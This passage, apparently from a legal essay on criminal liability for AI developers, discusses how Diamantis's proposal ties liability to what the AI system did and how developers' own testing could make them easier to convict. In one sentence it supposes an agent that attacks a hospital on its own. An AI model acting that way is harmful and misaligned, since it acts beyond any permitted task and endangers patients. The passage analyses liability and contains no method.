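Diamantis's proposal leads to the same result for all four developers because it depends on what the AI system did. An agent that attacked a hospital on its own would be a much clearer case than a chatbot that answered a poisoner's question. The court would also need a pattern of conduct from which to infer a state of mind. The two developers that tested might have recorded such a pattern in their own evaluations, and testing would then again have made them easier to convict.
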